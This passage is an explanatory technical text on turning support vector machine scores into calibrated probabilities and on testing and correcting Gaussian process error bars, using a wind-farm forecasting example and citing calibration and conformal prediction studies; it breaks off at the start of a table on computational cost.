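Suppose the true chance of enough wind at some input is η. The average hinge loss of a score f between −1 and 1 is

η(1 − f) + (1 − η)(1 + f) = 1 + f(1 − 2η)

This is a straight line in f, so the best score is at one end: f = 1 if η is above ½ and f = −1 if it is below. At η = 0.6, the average loss is 1 for a score of 0, 0.8 for a score of 1 and 1.2 for a score of 2. At η = 0.99, the three losses are 1, 0.02 and 0.03. The best score is 1 in both cases, although the outcome is uncertain in the first hour and almost certain in the second.

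Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Comment on "Support Vector Machines with Applications"*, use this calculation to argue that the support vector machine is a poor starting point for estimating probabilities. With a suitable kernel and enough data, the trained score converges to +1 or −1 everywhere, so it shows only whether the probability η is above or below ½. With log loss, the best score is log(η/(1 − η)), which is 0.41 for η = 0.6 and 4.6 for η = 0.99, so the probability can be calculated from the score.

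Platt (1999) points out that a kernel classifier trained with log loss uses every training example in its predictions, while a support vector machine uses only some. Bartlett and colleagues note that this sparseness and the ability to estimate probabilities seem to be incompatible. As the training set grows, the share of examples that become support vectors approaches twice the error rate of the best possible classifier, so even a support vector machine uses many examples on noisy problems.

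Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015), in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*, calculate the loss in an example where the true probability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Once all scores have collapsed to ±1, the best available forecasts are 75% and 25%, with an average log loss (base 2) of 0.811, compared with 0.721 for the true probabilities.

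That result holds in the limit of unlimited data. With a finite training set, the penalty on ‖w‖ stops the score from jumping between −1 and 1, so the score rises gradually across the boundary. Hours with higher scores usually have a higher chance of enough wind, and the conversion methods use this relationship.

### Platt scaling

Platt's method trains the support vector machine as usual and then fits a logistic curve with two parameters:

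p = 1/(1 + exp(Af + B))

A is normally negative, so that a higher score gives a higher probability. The steps are as follows.

1. Collect scores for examples that the machine did not train on. Training pushes the scores of its own examples towards the correct side of the margin, so a curve fitted to them would be overconfident. One can hold back part of the data, or use cross-validation: split the data into three parts, score each part with a machine trained on the other two, and pool the scores. The final machine can then train on all the data.
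2. Replace the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softer targets. If the held-out set has N₊ positive and N₋ negative examples, the targets are (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2).
3. Choose A and B by maximum likelihood, which here means minimising the sum of −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p) over the held-out examples, where t is the target.
4. For a new input, compute f and put it into the formula.

The softer targets matter most when the held-out data are few or easy to separate. Suppose eight windy hours all score 1 and eight calm hours all score −1. With targets of 1 and 0, the likelihood keeps improving as the curve gets steeper, so A goes to minus infinity. The softened targets are 0.9 and 0.1, which give a best fit of A = −2.2 and B = 0, and a score of 1 then gives a probability of 90%. The search for A and B can also have numerical problems. *A note on Platt's probabilistic outputs for support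 vector machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng, 2007) gives an algorithm that avoids them and provably converges.

If A = −2 and B = 0, a score of 1 gives a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88, a score of 0.2 gives 0.60, and a score of 0 gives 0.50. The wind farm manager sells when the probability exceeds 0.8, which means a score above 0.69.

Silva Filho and colleagues explain that a logistic curve is the right shape when the scores in each class are normally distributed, with the same variance in both classes. For example, if the scores of windy hours are centred on 1 and those of calm hours on −1, both with variance 1, and the two are equally common, then A = −2 and B = 0 are exactly right. *Probability calibration*, a guide for the Python package scikit-learn, warns that the curve can fit badly when one class is rare, because its scores may have a different spread from the other's.

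*TorchKM* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that trains kernel machines on graphics processors (GPUs), and it tests Platt scaling under good conditions. The simulated data had two classes, each a mixture of ten Gaussian clusters, with ten inputs per example. A support vector machine trained on 10,000 examples and calibrated with Platt scaling had an expected calibration error of 0.044 and a Brier score of 0.130 on 1,000 test cases. A constant forecast of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. With 1,000 cases in ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show a calibration error of up to about 0.03 by chance, so 0.044 is a good result. However, the test cases came from the same distribution as the training data, and the experiment did not compare the result with an uncalibrated machine or a rival method.

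The library's main contribution is speed. The usual way to choose C is to try many values with cross-validation, which requires training hundreds of machines. TorchKM decomposes the kernel matrix once, in O(n³) time, and reuses the result for every value of C and every split. To leave an example out, it sets that example's label to 0. The example's hinge loss is then 1 whatever its score, so it no longer affects training, and the kernel matrix stays the same. The times below are for the whole process with 50 values of C and ten-fold cross-validation.

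| Training examples | Inputs per example | scikit-learn (ordinary processor) | ThunderSVM (GPU) | TorchKM (GPU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,131 s | 38 s | 23 s |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 14,323 s | 279 s | 38 s |
| 20,000 | 1,000 | over 8 hours | 581 s | 129 s |

Much of the gap between the first column of times and the other two comes from hardware. A fairer comparison is with ThunderSVM, an earlier GPU library. TorchKM is 1.6 to 7 times as fast as ThunderSVM in these three rows.

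### Isotonic regression and Venn-Abers predictors

Isotonic regression drops the assumption of a logistic curve and requires only that the probability never falls as the score rises. Sort the held-out examples by score, start with each label as its own estimate, and whenever an estimate is higher than the next one, replace both with their average. Repeat until no estimate is out of order. For example:

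| Score | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough wind? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The third and fourth hours were out of order, so they share an estimate of 0.5. The result is a step function, which can follow any rising shape but also fits noise in small samples. Here it gives a probability of 100% to every hour that scores above 0.7, based on two examples. If one such hour turns out calm, the log loss is infinite.

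The choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression depends on the number of held-out examples. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2012), in *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting*, varied that number from 32 to 8,192 on eight two-class problems. They used boosted decision trees, in which each new tree concentrates on the earlier trees' errors. Platt scaling had the lower squared error with fewer than about 2,000 examples. According to the scikit-learn guide, isotonic regression performs as well as or better than Platt scaling above about 1,000 examples.

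In experiments from the mid-2000s, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also compared ten learning methods before and after calibration on 1,000 held-out cases. Support vector machines were among the four methods that gained most. After calibration they ranked just behind boosted trees, in a group with random forests, neural networks and bagged trees. The size of their gain means little, because the scores used for the "before" figure were stretched linearly to run from 0 to 1, which they describe as a poor way to scale them. The neural networks of that time were already well calibrated, and calibrating them made them slightly worse.

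Venn-Abers predictors address the overconfidence of isotonic regression by running it twice for each new input, adding the new score to the held-out set first with label 0 and then with label 1. Suppose a new hour scores 1.5 in the example above. With label 0, the last three estimates pool to p₀ = 0.67, and with label 1, the estimate is p₁ = 1. The predictor outputs both. If the user needs a single number, Vovk and colleagues recommend p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 0.75 here, compared with 1 from isotonic regression.

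If all the examples are independent draws from one distribution, the method guarantees that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated. The calibrated one is computed with the true label, which is unknown at prediction time, so the guarantee is useful when the two probabilities are close together, as they are with a large held-out set. The method takes little computation, because sorting the held-out scores once prepares the answers for all future inputs.

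Vovk and colleagues tested the method on census data, predicting whether a person's income is above a threshold. They trained on 4,000 people, calibrated on 1,000 and tested on the remaining 43,842. For the support vector machine, the log loss to base 2 was 0.522 with Platt scaling, infinite with isotonic regression and 0.502 with Venn-Abers. A version that combines several splits of the data reached 0.500 and had the lowest log loss for all six learning methods in the test. The improvement over Platt scaling is about 4%, so Platt scaling remains a reasonable default with a few hundred held-out examples. Venn-Abers is better when a few overconfident errors would do serious harm, or when the gap between its two probabilities is useful. Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee but returns a set of possible answers instead of a probability.

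### Many classes, and temperature scaling

With more than two classes, one option, described in the scikit-learn guide, is to train a support vector machine for each class to separate it from the rest, calibrate each machine, and divide the resulting probabilities by their sum. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 become 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that dividing by the sum can spoil the calibration.

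The other option, pairwise coupling, trains a machine for every pair of classes and finds class probabilities that agree with all the pairwise ones. Suppose the classes are calm, usable and stormy, and the machines give usable over calm 67%, usable over stormy 86% and calm over stormy 75%. The only probabilities that fit are 60% usable, 30% calm and 10% stormy. Real pairwise estimates usually contradict each other slightly, so the software finds the class probabilities that fit them most closely. Ten classes need 45 machines, but each trains on only two classes' data, which often takes less time in total when training time grows faster than the number of examples.

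Neural networks usually handle many classes, and the last layer produces one raw score, or logit, for each. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling, a simplified form of Platt scaling, to correct overconfident networks. It divides every logit by one number T before the softmax and chooses T to minimise log loss on held-out data. With logits of 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2% at T = 1, and 67%, 24% and 9% at T = 2.

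With two classes, the softmax depends only on the difference f between the logits, and temperature scaling becomes 1/(1 + exp(−f/T)). This is Platt's formula with A = −1/T and B = 0. Dividing by T preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted class never changes, and fitting a single parameter takes little data. Valdenegro-Toro describes a variant with a separate temperature for each class, which can correct for class imbalance but can also change the order of the logits, and therefore the accuracy.

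### Inputs far from the data

Platt scaling, isotonic regression and Venn-Abers predictors all use only the score. With a squared-exponential kernel, that score approaches the bias b far from the training data. In the example with nine windy hours and one calm one, b was 0.8, so Platt scaling with A = −2 and B = 0 gives every remote input a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.6)) = 0.83. This is above the manager's threshold, so the manager would sell for any hour on any day without data.

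Good calibration on held-out data does not rule this out, because the held-out hours resemble the training hours. The guarantee for Venn-Abers predictors does not rule it out either, since it assumes new inputs come from the same distribution.

A Gaussian process classifier also gives the same probability to all remote inputs, but that probability accounts for uncertainty about the hidden function. Suppose the function at these inputs has a mean of 1.6, which the logistic curve converts to 0.83, and a standard deviation of 5. Averaging the logistic curve over this distribution gives 0.62, and the manager would not sell. The model also returns the standard deviation, and its large value shows that the 0.62 reflects missing data.

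Making the conversion depend on the input helps only partly. Leathart, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Probability Calibration Trees*, grow a decision tree on the original inputs and fit a separate Platt-style curve in each leaf. Across 32 datasets and four types of model, including support vector machines, their method had lower average error than a single Platt or isotonic curve. It suits large datasets in which a model is overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. But the outermost leaves extend indefinitely, so even an input far from the training data gets the curve of the leaf it falls in.

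### Kernel models with a variance of their own

The relevance vector machine, which Michael Tipping introduced around 2000, is a probabilistic model that, like a support vector machine, predicts with a weighted sum of kernels centred on training points. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and its own variance, and training fits these variances by maximising the marginal likelihood. Most of the variances shrink to zero, which removes the corresponding points from the sum and often leaves fewer terms than a support vector machine has.

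The relevance vector machine gives an error bar, but like the support vector machine's probability, it can be wrong far from the data. Suppose a single point remains at noon, its weight has prior variance 1, and the length scale is 1 hour. The function is the weight times the kernel, so its standard deviation before any data is 1 at noon, 0.61 at one o'clock and 0.01 at three o'clock. Data can only reduce these values. A Gaussian process with the same kernel starts at 1 everywhere, and its standard deviation at three o'clock was still 0.99 after two readings. The relevance vector machine's standard deviation is therefore smallest where it has no information. The method is a good choice for fast predictions with a noise estimate when new inputs stay within the range of the data.

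Another approach keeps the hinge loss and treats it as part of a probability model. Peter Sollich showed in 2002 that support vector machine training can be read as finding the most probable function under a Gaussian process prior, with exp(−hinge loss) as the likelihood of a label. The likelihoods of the two labels should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.74 when the score f is 0 and 1.14 when it is 1. *Mean field variational Bayesian inference for support vector machine classification* (2013) distinguishes formulations that correct for this from those that ignore it. For scores between −1 and 1, dividing by the sum gives the positive label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2f)), which is Platt's curve with A = −2 and B = 0.

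*Permuted and Augmented Stick-Breaking Bayesian Multinomial Regression* (2016) describes an identity that makes this reading practical. The exponential of minus twice the hinge loss is a mixture of Gaussians, with one hidden variable per example. Once those variables are fixed, the posterior is Gaussian and the formulas for Gaussian process regression apply. Earlier methods used a single best guess for each hidden variable. *Bayesian Nonlinear Support Vector Machines for Big Data* (2017) instead approximately averages over its possible values, using an algorithm that scales to large datasets.

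The resulting model's variance grows away from the data, as a Gaussian process's does. It is in effect a Gaussian process classifier with an unusual likelihood, so it is worth using mainly when you want the hinge loss and need the variance. For a new project, an ordinary Gaussian process classifier is simpler because its likelihood is already a true probability.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs with a one-class machine

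A cheaper remedy is to leave the classifier as it is and add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. The one-class support vector machine, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues developed around 2000, trains on inputs without labels and draws a boundary around most of them. Its score is

g(x) = Σ aᵢ k(xᵢ, x) − ρ

with weights that add up to 1 and a threshold ρ that training also determines. A negative score marks an input as unfamiliar. The user sets a number ν between 0 and 1, which is an upper limit on the share of training points outside the boundary and a lower limit on the share that are support vectors.

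With readings at noon, one o'clock and three o'clock, a length scale of 1 hour, and ν small enough that no training point may fall outside the boundary, the weights are 0.35, 0.21 and 0.45, and ρ is 0.48. Half past twelve has a score g of 0.03, so it counts as familiar. Two o'clock is just outside the boundary at −0.03, and eight in the evening scores −0.48. The kernel's decay with distance misled the classifier, but it is useful here because a kernel sum near zero now indicates that a point is unlike the data. The manager can use the Platt probability when g is positive and refuse to sell when g is negative.

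The detector's score is not a probability, and it cannot fall below −ρ, so eight in the evening and the following week count as equally unfamiliar. The score also depends on the length scale. With 0.1 hours instead of 1, half past twelve scores −0.33 and becomes unfamiliar too. Checking the length scale directly requires examples of unfamiliar inputs, with which one can compute the AUROC. If a Gaussian process already runs on the same data, its posterior variance can identify unfamiliar inputs instead. The one-class machine makes sense next to an existing support vector machine, because it needs no labels and keeps only its support vectors for prediction.

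## Testing the stated uncertainty and correcting it

A Gaussian process produces probabilities without the separate curve that a support vector machine needs. But its error bars are accurate only if its assumptions are correct, so they also need to be tested on held-out data.

### What the theory guarantees

If curves are drawn at random from a prior and noise is added exactly as the noise model describes, a Gaussian process with the same kernel, hyperparameters and noise model will give a 95% interval at any input that contains the true value in 95% of draws. That 95% is an average over all the curves the prior can produce, but the real wind follows a single curve that was not drawn from the prior. Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees* that the stated coverage at new points is not guaranteed in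 that case.

A kernel with the wrong smoothness can make the stated uncertainty very inaccurate. In the earlier example, the wind was measured at noon and one o'clock. If the user assumes the squared-exponential kernel, the forecast for half past twelve is 0.546 times the sum of the two readings (relative to the mean), with a stated standard deviation of 0.19. If the wind really follows the jagged Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2, the variance of the forecast's error is 1 − 4 × 0.546 × 0.607 + 0.546² × 2.756 = 0.50, a standard deviation of 0.70, and the 95% interval contains the true wind speed only about 40% of the time. If the wind is smooth and the user assumes the jagged kernel, the interval almost always contains the true speed but is more than twice as wide as it needs to be.

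Jaber and colleagues saw both effects in a simulator of clogging in the steam generators of nuclear reactors. They trained on 800 runs and tested on 200. The smoothest kernel they tried, the Matérn with ν = 5/2, had the lowest prediction error but the worst coverage, since its 95% intervals contained only 88.5% of the test values. The kernel with ν = 1/2 covered 97.5%, but its intervals were almost three times as wide.

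On the windy coast, a single length scale tends to make the intervals too narrow on gusty afternoons and too wide on steady nights.

Uneven noise has a similar effect. Suppose the gauge's error has a standard deviation of 0.5 at night and 1.5 in the afternoon, with equal numbers of readings from each. A model with a single noise variance estimates a standard deviation of about 1.12. Even if its predictions of the true wind speed are exact, its 95% intervals cover practically every night reading and 86% of the afternoon ones. Noise may also have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so that extreme errors occur more often than the model predicts. *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) lists both problems as common and notes that Gaussian noise models remain attractive because they are much easier to compute with.

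Fitting the hyperparameters to few points adds another error, because the error bar ignores the other settings that explain the data almost as well.

More data does not always make a Gaussian process's stated uncertainty more reliable. In *Can we trust Bayesian uncertainty quantification from Gaussian process priors*, Hadji and Szábo (2019) study a slightly modified squared-exponential kernel whose length scale is chosen by maximising the marginal likelihood. They examine the frequentist coverage of the model's 95% region for the whole curve, meaning how often the region contains a fixed true curve. For a large class of true curves, the region is overconfident and its coverage goes to zero as the data accumulate. Widening the region by a logarithmic factor corrects this, but only under further conditions on the true curve.

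Matérn kernels have milder problems. Toni Karvonen and colleagues showed in 2020 that when the data are noise-free and only the overall scale is fitted, the ratio of the actual error to the stated standard deviation grows at most like the square root of the number of data points, for functions that suit the kernel. Quadrupling the data therefore at most roughly doubles the worst-case ratio.

These are worst cases, but the stated coverage can also be wrong on ordinary test functions. Pion and Vazquez (2025), in *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions*, fitted Matérn kernels by maximum likelihood to 20 noise-free points per input dimension. Their 95% intervals covered 88% of new points on Goldstein–Price and 100% on Branin, both of which have two inputs.

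Better hyperparameters may not be enough to calibrate a Gaussian process. In *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction*, Pion and Vazquez (2024) tried many random hyperparameter settings on 150 points from the Goldstein–Price function. None gave perfectly calibrated predictions, so the correction had to come from outside the model.

### The test

Testing the stated uncertainty requires data set aside before fitting. At the training points, a Gaussian process without a noise term has intervals of zero width that each contain the observed value, so coverage there is 100% however bad the model is.

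For each held-out point, compute the standardised residual

z = (reading − predicted mean) / predicted standard deviation

The standardized error z is the observed value minus the predicted mean, divided by the predicted standard deviation, which includes the noise variance. If the error bars are right, the average of z² is about 1, and 95% of the z values lie between −1.96 and 1.96. Repeating this count at other levels gives a plot of observed against nominal coverage, which should follow the diagonal.

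Suppose the wind farm holds out 1,000 hours and finds the following.

| Nominal level | Limit on the size of z | Points inside | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 418 | 42% |
| 80% | 1.28 | 705 | 71% |
| 90% | 1.64 | 821 | 82% |
| 95% | 1.96 | 890 | 89% |

The 6-point shortfall at 95% is too large to be chance. If the true coverage were 95%, the observed share among 1,000 held-out points would have a standard deviation of √(0.95 × 0.05/1,000) = 0.0069, or 0.7 percentage points, and the shortfall is more than eight times that. With only 50 held-out points, the standard deviation would be 3.1 points, and an observed share of 89% would be unremarkable.

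The 0.7 is valid only if the points are independent. Consecutive hours have similar weather, so 1,000 consecutive hours give less information than 1,000 hours scattered over the year. Holding out whole days or weeks is better, and it also stops the model from predicting each held-out hour from its neighbours.

If data are too scarce to set any aside, a Gaussian process can predict each training point from all the others without refitting. *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression* (Papadopoulos, 2023) uses the textbook formulas for this. The variance of the prediction for point i is 1 divided by the i-th diagonal entry of (K + σ²I)⁻¹, and the residual is the point's weight times that variance. For the noon reading in the earlier example, the weight was 1.084 and the diagonal entry 1.549, so the residual is 0.70, the standard deviation is 0.80, and z = 0.87.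 These residuals are somewhat optimistic if the same points also determined the hyperparameters.

Coverage does not measure whether the intervals are needlessly wide, so it should be reported with a proper score, such as the negative log likelihood. For the 1,000 hours, the average z² is 1.50. Correcting the error bars, as described below, lowers the negative log likelihood by an average of 0.047 per point.

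### Coverage by region

Overall coverage can be right while coverage in each part of the data is wrong. Suppose that in another test, 950 of 1,000 points fall inside the 95% intervals, made up of 499 of the 500 night hours and 451 of the 500 afternoon hours. Overall coverage is exactly 95%, but the afternoon intervals cover about 90% of the afternoon points, and the afternoon may be when the manager sells most of the electricity.

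Pion and Vazquez (2025) construct an extreme case. The true function is a constant, and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model predicts a curve that rises from far below the constant at one end to far above it at the other, with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. They choose the curve so that its errors over all inputs follow a normal distribution with that standard deviation. The model therefore passes every test of overall calibration, but its 80% intervals miss the true value at every input in the outer 20% and contain it at all the others.

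It makes sense to split the held-out data by the inputs that are likely to matter, such as hour, season or wind direction, and by the predicted standard deviation. Each group needs enough points, because the sampling error is 1 percentage point with 500 points and 3.1 with 50. Among 20 groups, about one will look bad by chance.

### Rescaling the error bars

The simplest correction multiplies every standard deviation by one number. Among the 1,000 held-out hours, the 95th percentile of |z| is 2.40, whereas a calibrated model would have 1.96, so the correction factor is 2.40/1.96 = 1.22.

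Correcting the standard deviation leaves the predicted means unchanged but can change decisions. For a forecast of 9 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of at least 8 was 84%, above the manager's threshold of 80%. With the corrected standard deviation of 1.22, the chance is 79%, and the manager no longer sells. The corrected model needs to be checked on data not used for fitting or correction.

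A single factor can't correct every error in the stated uncertainty, because it widens the night intervals along with the afternoon ones and keeps the distribution bell-shaped. If errors are larger in one direction than the other, or if extreme errors are too common, the factor that corrects the 95% interval may make the 50% interval less accurate.

*Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression* (Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon, 2018) presents a method that corrects the shape of the predictive distribution by extending the idea of Platt scaling to continuous outcomes. For each held-out point, the method computes the probability that the model gave to a value at or below the actual one. These probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the forecasts are calibrated, and pile up at both ends if the error bars are too narrow. For each stated probability p, the method then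 finds the share of these probabilities that are at or below p, and fits a rising curve through the results by isotonic regression. The fitted curve then adjusts every probability in a new forecast. For example, if only 80 of 100 outcomes fell below the model's 95% point, the method relabels it as the 80% point.

Kuleshov and colleagues tested this on eight small datasets with Bayesian linear regression and a Bayesian neural network. Their calibration error, a sum of squared gaps between nominal and observed frequencies, fell on all eight datasets for the network. For the linear model, it fell on six and rose slightly on the other two. The method needs more held-out data than fitting a single factor does, and since it applies one curve to all inputs, it can't correct differences between night and afternoon either.

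### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a correction with a guarantee that holds even if the model is wrong. Its developers first built it around support vector machines, but it works with any predictor. The split version has four steps.

1. Fit the model on one part of the data.
2. Score each held-out point by how badly the model predicted it, for example by the size of z.
3. Sort the scores. With 1,000 held-out points and a target of 95%, take the 951st smallest. (The rule is 0.95 × 1,001, rounded up.)
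4. For a new input, the interval contains every value whose score would be no larger than that one.

If the 951st score is 2.40, the interval is the predicted mean plus or minus 2.40 standard deviations. This is the same correction as before, with a slightly different rule for picking the percentile.

The rule works because the new point's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking of old and new scores together, so the chance that it is among the lowest 951 is 951/1,001, just over 95%. This assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the new point could just as well have been one of the held-out ones, as is the case for independent draws from one distribution. With fewer than 19 held-out points, the rule requires a score beyond the largest, so the 95% interval is infinite.

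The guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets as well as new points. Jaber and colleagues quote a formula for how much the coverage varies from one held-out set to another. With 1,000 held-out points, the coverage has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points around 95%. With 100 points, the standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points.

The guarantee holds on average, not for each input separately. *Reliable Uncertainty Estimation for Machine-Learned Multigroup Cross Sections Without Retraining* (2026) warns that split conformal intervals can therefore be too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others. If the score is the absolute error, every interval has the same width. Dividing the error by the predicted standard deviation makes the intervals wider where the Gaussian process is more uncertain. Both scores have the same coverage guarantee, but *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal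 Prediction* (2026) notes that scores which adapt to the input can give much shorter intervals when the noise varies between inputs.

The guarantee also fails under distribution shift. If the held-out hours are from summer and the manager uses the intervals in winter, a new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. Conformal prediction does not detect this change.

*Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (2026) argues that shorter intervals are not always better. Suppose the wind forecast has normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 1 in 95% of hours and 5 in the remaining, stormy hours. Intervals that cover 90% of outcomes in both conditions have an average width of 3.95. A method that gives an empty interval in every storm and slightly wider ones otherwise also covers 90% overall, with an average width of only 3.68,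 but it is useless in a storm. Checking coverage separately for calm and stormy hours would reveal the problem.

### Conformal Gaussian processes in practice

Splitting the data leaves fewer points for fitting the model, which matters when each point comes from a simulation that takes a lot of computing, so most studies that combine conformal prediction with Gaussian processes avoid it. Papadopoulos uses full conformal prediction, which considers every possible value for the new reading, adds the new input with that value to the data, and keeps the value if its score is not among the largest 5%. There are infinitely many values, but each residual changes linearly with the trial value, so the ranking can change at only a finite number of points, which the algorithm finds.

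Pion and Vazquez (2025) compared this method with the plain Gaussian process. The table gives their results for 95% intervals, averaged over 100 repetitions with 4,000 test points each.

| Test function | Inputs | Plain coverage | Conformal coverage | Conformal width (plain = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price | 2 | 88% | 93% | 1.59 |
| Rosenbrock | 6 | 91% | 93% | 1.08 |
| Dixon–Price | 4 | 92% | 93% | 1.06 |
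| Ackley | 4 | 93% | 93% | 0.99 |
| Hartmann | 3 | 95% | 94% | 0.99 |
| Branin | 2 | 100% | 96% | 0.60 |

The correction widens intervals that were too narrow, shortens those that were too wide, and makes little change to those that were nearly right.

Coverage still falls slightly short of 95% on five of the six functions. The guarantee does not strictly apply, because the points used to compute the scores were also used to choose the hyperparameters, while the new point was not. When Pion and Vazquez chose the hyperparameters on separate data for a six-input Hartmann function, average coverage matched the target. Using the same data for both steps gave poorer coverage with few points, but the difference nearly disappeared beyond about 20 points per input variable.

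Jaber and colleagues adapt the jackknife+, which scores each training point with a model trained on all the others. Its guarantee for a nominal 95% interval is only 90%, though it usually does better. A more cautious variant, the jackknife-minmax, uses the lowest and highest of these models' predictions and restores the 95%. These are their results on the steam generator data, with ν = 5/2:

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Average width |
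|---|---|---|
| Plain Gaussian process | 88.5% | 1.94 |
| Jackknife+ with Gaussian process | 91.0% | 1.77 |
| Jackknife-minmax with Gaussian process | 95.5% | 2.18 |

In the last two rows, the score is the error divided by the square root of the standard deviation, so the interval widths vary less between inputs than the plain model's do. This is how the jackknife+ could cover more test points with narrower intervals. It covers only five more of the 200 points than the plain model, but the jackknife-minmax result is clearly better than both.

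Another test used data on the performance of 209 computers, with the noise variance set by hand. The plain 95% intervals covered 41 of 42 test cases and had an average width of 84. A jackknife+ version covered 40 and had an average width of 39. A difference of one case is too small to show which method has better coverage, but the plain intervals were clearly much wider than necessary.

The manager wants to know how likely the wind is to reach 8 metres per second. Conformal predictive systems estimate that probability, which an interval does not give. In the simplest version, with a forecast of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, the wind reaches 8 if the standardized residual z is at least −2, so the probability is roughly the share of held-out standardized residuals above −2. Pion and Vazquez (2025) build such a system for Gaussian processes from leave-one-out residuals, along with a second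 method that fits a smooth curve to the residuals and has no conformal guarantee. On the Goldstein–Price function, both covered 93% at the 95% level, the same as full conformal prediction, but their average widths were more than four times the plain width, compared with 1.59 times for full conformal prediction.

### Large datasets and the noise variance

With a very large dataset, most hyperparameters stop affecting accuracy, but the noise variance still affects the error bars. Allison, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Leveraging Locality and Robustness to Achieve Massively Scalable Gaussian Process Regression* for a method that predicts at each new input by applying the usual formulas to only its m nearest training points. They set m to 400.

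As the training set grows, the m neighbours move closer to the new input, until their kernel scores with it and with one another are all practically equal to the signal variance, whatever the kernel and length scale. The prediction is then close to the plain average of the m readings. If the true noise variance is σ², the average squared error is σ²(1 + 1/m), where σ² is the noise in the new reading and σ²/m is the noise left in the average. Neither term depends on the model's hyperparameters.

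The stated variance, however, is about v(1 + 1/m) by the same algebra, where v is the noise variance that the user assumed. The kernel no longer contributes to it, because the data have removed nearly all the uncertainty about the function. The ratio of actual to stated squared error is therefore σ²/v, and more data won't bring it closer to 1. If the true noise variance σ² is 0.2 and the user assumes v = 0.1, the 95% intervals cover 83% of new readings. If the two values are swapped, they cover 99%.

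The correction is the rescaling described above, with the factor taken from the average of z² instead of the 95th percentile. Allison and colleagues compute this average on 1,000 held-out points and multiply both the noise variance and the signal variance by it. The predicted means stay the same because the common factor cancels in the formula for the mean. No other common factor gives a lower negative log likelihood on the held-out points. The two rules agree for bell-shaped errors, as in the wind farm example, where the average of 1.50 is the square of 1.22. They differ for heavy-tailed errors, and the 95% intervals can then have the wrong coverage even when the average of z² is 1.

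In tests, the method's hyperparameters were fitted on only 3,000 points. It was compared with a sparse Gaussian process, which summarises the data through 1,024 inducing points, and with several methods that combine many small Gaussian processes. It had lower error and lower negative log likelihood than these methods on six of seven datasets, which had between 4,600 and 1.6 million training points. On the largest dataset, training took about 30 seconds on a laptop, roughly a hundredth of the time the other methods needed.

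The theorem describes a limit, and real datasets can be far from it. On a road dataset with 340,000 training points and two inputs, replacing the squared-exponential kernel with the Matérn kernel with ν = 1/2 cut the error from 0.351 to 0.098. Even with hundreds of thousands of points, it is therefore worth comparing a few kernels on held-out data and then rescaling the variances for the one with the best score.

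## Estimating time and memory before training

An exact Gaussian process builds the full kernel matrix, and the time and memory it needs can be calculated from n, the number of training examples. For a support vector machine, they also depend on the data themselves, but a couple of short trial runs give a usable estimate. The nearest-neighbour method of Allison and colleagues never builds the full matrix, so it can handle more than a million training points on a laptop.

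### An exact Gaussian process

Each entry of the n × n kernel matrix K takes 8 bytes in double precision, so the whole matrix takes 8n² bytes. K is symmetric, so storing only one triangle roughly halves this. Single precision halves the memory again but keeps about 7 significant digits instead of about 16, which worsens the rounding errors that near-identical inputs cause.

The formulas for the mean and variance contain the inverse of A = K + σ²I. Good software avoids computing that inverse. It looks for a matrix L with zeros above the diagonal such that LLᵀ = A. This is the Cholesky factorisation, and it goes column by column:

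```
diagonal:   Lⱼⱼ = √(Aⱼⱼ − Σ Lⱼₖ²)             (sum over k < j)
below it:   Lᵢⱼ = (Aᵢⱼ − Σ Lᵢₖ Lⱼₖ) / Lⱼⱼ      (sum over k < j)
```

Computing an entry in column j takes about j multiplications and j subtractions, and the column has n − j entries below the diagonal. Summing 2j(n − j) over all columns gives 2(n³/2 − n³/3) = n³/3 operations.

For the two wind readings, L has 1.0050 and 0.8036 on the diagonal and 0.6035 below it. Multiplying the diagonal entries and squaring the product gives the determinant of the covariance matrix, 0.652, which is used to compute the marginal likelihood. Solving two triangular systems gives the weights for the two readings, 1.084 and −0.156. Each system takes only n² operations to solve, because each row gives one new unknown.

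Predicting a mean takes O(n) operations because it is a sum over the training examples, with one kernel score, one multiplication and one addition for each. Predicting a variance takes O(n²) operations because it requires solving another triangular system, with the new input's kernel scores on the right-hand side. With 100,000 examples, the mean takes 200,000 operations and the variance takes 10 billion, not counting the kernel scores. The variance also requires keeping L in memory, while the mean needs only the training inputs and one weight for each.

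The table assumes 10¹³ double-precision operations a second, roughly the speed of one data-centre graphics processor.

| Training examples | Memory for K | Operations per factorisation | Time per factorisation | Operations per predicted variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
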